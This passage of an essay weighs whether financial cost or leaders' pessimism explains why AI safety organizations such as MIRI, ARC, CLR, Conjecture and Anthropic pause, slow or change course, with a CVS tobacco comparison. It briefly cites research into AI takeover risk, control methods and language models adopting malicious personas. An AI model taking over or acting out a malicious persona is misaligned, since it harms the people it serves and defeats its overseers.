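The government's response put far more money at risk. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a label that could also have driven away businesses that work for the military. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court in March that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had earned $4.6 billion in 2025.

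The later figures show no sign that a loss on that scale held the company back, since it took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The refusal may have attracted customers, because Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within days. But Anthropic could not have counted on this when it refused, so the dispute is good evidence that its leaders will risk a lot of money for a principle.

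Anthropic's refusal is also hard to reconcile with the companies' reasoning about rivals. Anthropic must have known that another company might take its place, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, though it said the agreement included similar limits. That same month, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, partly because other developers would carry on without it.

The two decisions are consistent. A company can refuse to take part in surveillance because it considers surveillance wrong, whoever else does it, and still judge a pause by whether it makes the world safer. Refusing the Pentagon's terms also did not affect Anthropic's research. Anthropic could lose the government as a customer and still build the best model, but it would lose its lead in a long pause.

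### From six weeks to a long stop

These cases probably understate what companies usually lose by slowing down. Companies choose when to pause, and they tend to do it just after releasing a new model or when they have more customers than they can serve. Apart from the June withdrawal, every delay since 2025 happened in one of these situations or after a safety problem had made going ahead risky too.

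A longer pause would also cost a company disproportionately more. A company with a three-month lead that pauses for six weeks still has the better product when it resumes. After a second six-week pause it would be about level with its rival, and after a third it would have to persuade customers to keep buying a worse model. No pause so far has clearly put a company behind its rivals for long.

Investors, too, have seen only delays that didn't stop Anthropic's growth. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* put the company's market value after the November 30 rise at about 40 times its revenue over the previous year, a price that makes sense only if the company keeps growing quickly. If a long stop ended that growth and investors were then willing to pay only ten times revenue, the shares would lose three quarters of their value even if no customers had left.

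The low cost of a short pause is only weak evidence that a company can afford a long one, because the first few weeks use up slack that won't be available again. A high cost would have been strong evidence that a long pause is unaffordable. Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend its delay, and another six weeks would be a harder test of its willingness to pay than the first six.

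## Whether cost predicts who has changed course

Whatever Anthropic decides in January, we won't be able to tell whether cost explains why it differs from MIRI, because Anthropic's leaders are also less pessimistic than MIRI's. Some other organizations resemble MIRI in cost or in pessimism, but not both. The table sorts six organizations by how much money changing course would cost them and how pessimistic their leaders are.

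| Cost of changing | Moderately pessimistic leaders | Strongly pessimistic leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Alignment Research Center and Center on Long-Term Risk: kept doing research | MIRI: changed course |
| High | Anthropic and OpenAI: slowed in part | Conjecture: carried on for four years, then closed |

The cost of changing course counts as low if an organization has no investors or paying customers and could use its donations for different work. Leaders count as strongly pessimistic if they think alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time, and as moderately pessimistic if they fear a catastrophe but think research still has a fair chance of preventing it.

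If an organization's beliefs determine whether it changes course, MIRI and Conjecture should both have done so and the other four should not have. If the decision depends on cost instead, MIRI should still have changed course, but Conjecture should not have. The table omits expected effect, which can differ between two organizations in the same cell.

### Two nonprofits that kept doing research

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, expects modern machine learning to produce "severe misalignment" if developers scale it far enough. MIRI would agree, but ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, is more hopeful that people will cope. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about coming back as executive director, he gave a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

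ARC is working on a backup plan for that case. Its researchers want to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict how it will behave in new situations, and then train it to behave better. The plan requires that such explanations exist and that finding them is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than a 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

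Christiano estimates that a few years of this work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. On those figures, ARC should switch to campaigning only if a group its size could lower the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points that way. He doubts anyone can win a long halt. He expects campaigners to gain months or years, and thinks a four-year delay probably wouldn't happen even after dramatic evidence of danger. He expects that time to be chaotic, with too few people free to invent new methods, so he wants some of the thinking done beforehand.

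MIRI is less hopeful than Christiano about research and more hopeful about a long halt. Neither disagreement is about money. Christiano left ARC to lead AI safety work at a US government institute and then returned to research, a move in the opposite direction to MIRI's. He still advises governments part-time and may do more of it later.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale, mainly by studying conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems. It had a natural opportunity to change course in 2025, when its executive director stepped down in January and one of the two successors left in August. Instead it settled on two main lines of research: how language models come to adopt malicious personas, and how AI systems could bargain without leaving any party worse off than it would otherwise have been.

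CLR planned to add up to three researchers on personas in 2026 and to raise $400,000, partly to maintain 12 months of reserves. That is slightly less than MIRI had in reserve when it announced in 2020 that its main program had failed. CLR is also drafting proposals on bargaining that AI companies could adopt, so it does some policy work while continuing its research.

CLR's review of the year does not discuss leaving research, and CLR may have had little reason to discuss it. MIRI's old plan depended on alignment succeeding, whereas CLR's work on avoiding the very worst outcomes could matter most if alignment fails. So CLR's leaders could become as pessimistic about alignment as MIRI's without losing their reason to do research.

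ARC and CLR had no shareholders or huge contracts to hold them back, so having little to lose is clearly not enough to make a worried organization change course. The cost explanation's main prediction is that among *equally* worried organizations, those with less to lose will change course first. ARC and CLR do not refute that prediction, because they do not share the particular belief that made MIRI move.

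### What became of Conjecture

The best test would be a company whose leaders are as pessimistic as MIRI's, and Conjecture comes closest. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in London to scale up alignment research. It raised about $10 million in venture capital. Its April 2022 launch announcement listed investors including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

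Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, voiced alarm publicly from early on. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That year he also proposed a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model. Neither step required Conjecture to give up its own work.

The company had meanwhile grown from seven people to 20. In *Conjecture*, a post for the company's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) admitted that most of what it had tried had failed and that nobody had any solution to alignment. But the company was now "all in" on cognitive emulation, which aimed at the easier problem of control. The plan was to break a task into small steps like those of human reasoning, build a system that performed each step reliably, and combine the steps. Users would then know in advance what the system could and could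 not do.

Conjecture was already working with its first business customers. Leahy argued that reliable, controllable AI was also what companies wanted to buy, and wrote that Conjecture had "never been so certain" of having a path forward.

According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a personal website's digest of his interviews and writing, limited funding and commercial competition led Conjecture to redirect its safety research and to change its product in 2025. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had been advising. Its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI.

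The cost explanation fits this sequence fairly well. Leahy campaigned for a pause while he had investors and customers, but made campaigning his main work only when Conjecture was closing and he had little business left to lose. The pressures on Conjecture also led it toward a product it could sell, as the explanation predicts for a company that depends on investors.

Belief explains Leahy's timing about as well as cost does. In early 2024 he was pessimistic about everyone else's approach and hopeful about his own, so he had a reason to continue that had nothing to do with money. By 2026 that approach had failed, at least as a business, and he turned to governments. MIRI, which had no investors, went through much the same stages and also took years.

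Conjecture therefore belongs in its cell only with reservations. While the company was healthy, its founder, Leahy, was not strongly pessimistic about its plan, and once the plan had failed, the company had little to lose by giving it up. Conjecture then closed instead of making campaigning its main activity, and Leahy took a different job. He has argued that competition does not remove a builder's responsibility, because anyone can choose to stop, but Conjecture's end does not show a healthy company making that choice.

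### What CVS gave up with cigarettes

Conjecture's $10 million was also less than MIRI spent in 2023 and 2024 combined. Changing course would still have been expensive for Conjecture because it had little other money, so it is unclear whether the amount at stake matters or its share of the organization's funds.

An example from outside AI suggests that the share matters more. In February 2014 CVS, one of the largest American pharmacy chains, announced that it would stop selling tobacco because cigarettes were incompatible with its purpose of improving health. It stopped that September. CVS expected to lose about $2 billion in sales a year, including other goods that smokers picked up while buying cigarettes. Its revenue in 2013 was about $126.8 billion, so the share was

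$2 billion ÷ $126.8 billion ≈ 1.6%.

The expected loss of profit was proportionally larger, at about 17 cents a share, or roughly 4%. CVS gave up more money each year than MIRI has spent in its whole history, yet its total revenue rose by about 10% in 2014 because its other businesses were growing.

CVS also stood to gain from dropping cigarettes, because selling them made it harder to become a health care company that hospitals and insurers would want as a partner. The real cost was therefore probably below the published estimate.

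The contract that Anthropic gave up in its dispute with the Pentagon was worth a similar share, at most about 4% of its 2025 revenue, although the company risked much more. Ending all sales would cost it all of its revenue. A cigarette manufacturer with CVS's doubts would be a closer parallel to that decision than CVS, because it would have no pharmacy income to rely on.

However, the share an organization gives up cannot alone explain MIRI's decision. MIRI gave up most of what it had been doing for years, a far larger share than CVS gave up. It could do this because it kept its reserves and its purpose. What an organization would have left may be a better predictor of whether it changes course than the amount or share it would give up.

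As with ARC and CLR, a small loss made it possible for CVS to stop selling cigarettes, but it doesn't explain why CVS stopped and its competitors didn't. Walgreens and Rite Aid also sold cigarettes alongside medicines and could have survived without them, but they carried on.

CVS also faced the objection that its customers would buy their cigarettes elsewhere. Many did, but not all. Jennifer Polinski and colleagues, most of them CVS researchers, later found that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop buying them than households that had bought them elsewhere. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because a shop that gains CVS's customers does not use the revenue to develop a more dangerous product, as a competing AI company might.

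### The pledge and the price

Comparing Anthropic with itself over time avoids some of the differences between organizations. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, compares changes to the company's safety policy with its valuation and observes that each weakening came at a higher valuation. The table extends that comparison to November.

| Date | What Anthropic did | Approximate value of the company |
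|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Published the policy, with its pledge to pause | $4 billion |
| October 2024 | Replaced some numerical thresholds with descriptive ones | $18 billion, from earlier that year |
| February 2026 | Withdrew the pledge | $380 billion |
| By June 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Confirmed a training delay and began a 14-day wait before using new models in research | $1.42 trillion |

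The revisions did weaken Anthropic's policy. Within a week of the October 2024 revision, SaferAI, an independent group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, moving it from "moderate" to "weak." A year later, it cut the score again, to 1.7. The probability on a prediction market that Anthropic would ever pause under the policy fell from about a third to about 2%, dropping further at each revision.

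The essay attributes the pattern to investors' expectations. By its account, Anthropic needed annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030 to justify the valuation it had reached by May, and a company cannot promise both that growth and a readiness to stop. The two promises do conflict, and Anthropic's computing contracts are even clearer evidence of this. But the dates are poor evidence that the conflict caused the revisions.

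Anthropic's valuation rose in every funding round between 2023 and 2026, so later policy changes would have come at higher valuations whether they made the policy stricter or looser. The dates of these changes therefore can't show whether the valuation influenced them. Testing that would require a period in which the valuation fell, or a company whose valuation stayed level.

The capability of the models, the strength of competitors and the mood in Washington also changed as Anthropic's value did. Each of these could have led Anthropic to weaken the policy even if its value had stayed at $4 billion.

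Google offers a partial test of whether cost explains these decisions, because it depends much less on frontier models than Anthropic does. In February 2025, a year before Anthropic withdrew its pledge, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI reserved a comparable right that April. Since Google set this condition earlier and has large other businesses, the rising cost to Anthropic of changing course is probably not the main reason Anthropic set the same condition, though it could have affected how far Anthropic went.

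According to the essay, Anthropic's first policy already reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers would not match them. The company was then worth $4 billion and had almost none of its present contracts. Its reasoning about rivals therefore came before most of the money, though it may have become more attractive as the money grew.

The most recent changes do not fit the pattern. Between February and June, while its value more than doubled, Anthropic gave the Trust power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These reviews check models it has already built and do not oblige it to pause. By November the company was worth more than ever, and it delayed a training run and imposed the 14-day wait on itself.

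*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* said in advance that the strongest evidence against its argument would be Anthropic delaying or stopping something material, and telling its shareholders why, once its shares existed. The November delay comes close, although Anthropic decided on it before its shares were trading, and six weeks may not count as material. The delay weakens the claim that a rising price makes a company steadily less willing to stop, but it does not restore the obligation to stop that Anthropic gave up in February.

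### Who joins which organization

Six organizations are too few for a statistical test, and the most informative cell contains only Conjecture, whose placement there is doubtful. If Conjecture belongs in the left-hand column, the table has no example of strongly pessimistic leaders for whom changing course is expensive.

The cases are not a random sample either. MIRI is well known partly because it changed course, and ARC and CLR are useful comparisons because they did not. A fair estimate of how often low-cost changes of course happen would need a list of every nonprofit that had worked on alignment, including those that closed quietly.

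There is much more evidence on why organizations abandon ordinary AI systems. In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed about 160 sources, then examined cases from an AI incident database and a survey of practitioners. They grouped the reasons into ethical concerns, outside feedback, technical difficulties, organizational dynamics, limited resources and legal concerns. In the cases they examined, organizations often stopped for reasons largely unrelated to ethics.

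That makes Conjecture's end look fairly typical, and is a reason to be careful when an organization gives principle as its only motive. But most of these decisions concerned a single system, and dropping one is more like CVS ending cigarette sales than a developer abandoning its main business.

A larger sample of AI safety organizations would still have a problem, because people choose where to work partly based on their beliefs. Suppose 50 strong pessimists and 50 moderate ones are looking for jobs. Of the strong pessimists, 45 join nonprofits, and 45 of the moderates join companies. Suppose also that every strong pessimist favors changing course, no moderate does, and cost influences nobody.

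The nonprofits then employ 45 strong pessimists and five moderates, so 90% of their staff favor a change, compared with only 10% at the companies. An observer would see organizations change course where the cost is low and carry on where it is high, as the cost explanation predicts, even though cost had not influenced anyone's opinion.

Some of this sorting shows up in people's careers. Hubinger went from MIRI to Anthropic, Leahy went from a company to a campaign for a ban, and Coxon and Benton left Anthropic. When people can move this easily, pessimism may lead them to switch jobs without changing what any organization does.

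Money can influence both who stays at a company and what they come to believe. Researchers could separate these effects better by following the same people over time and recording what they believed before they joined, what they owned and whether they later favored a stop. A survey taken only after people have chosen their employers would mix the two effects.

Sorting also makes an organization's past choices harder to reverse. If MIRI's leaders regained hope in alignment research, they would have to find a new team to do it.
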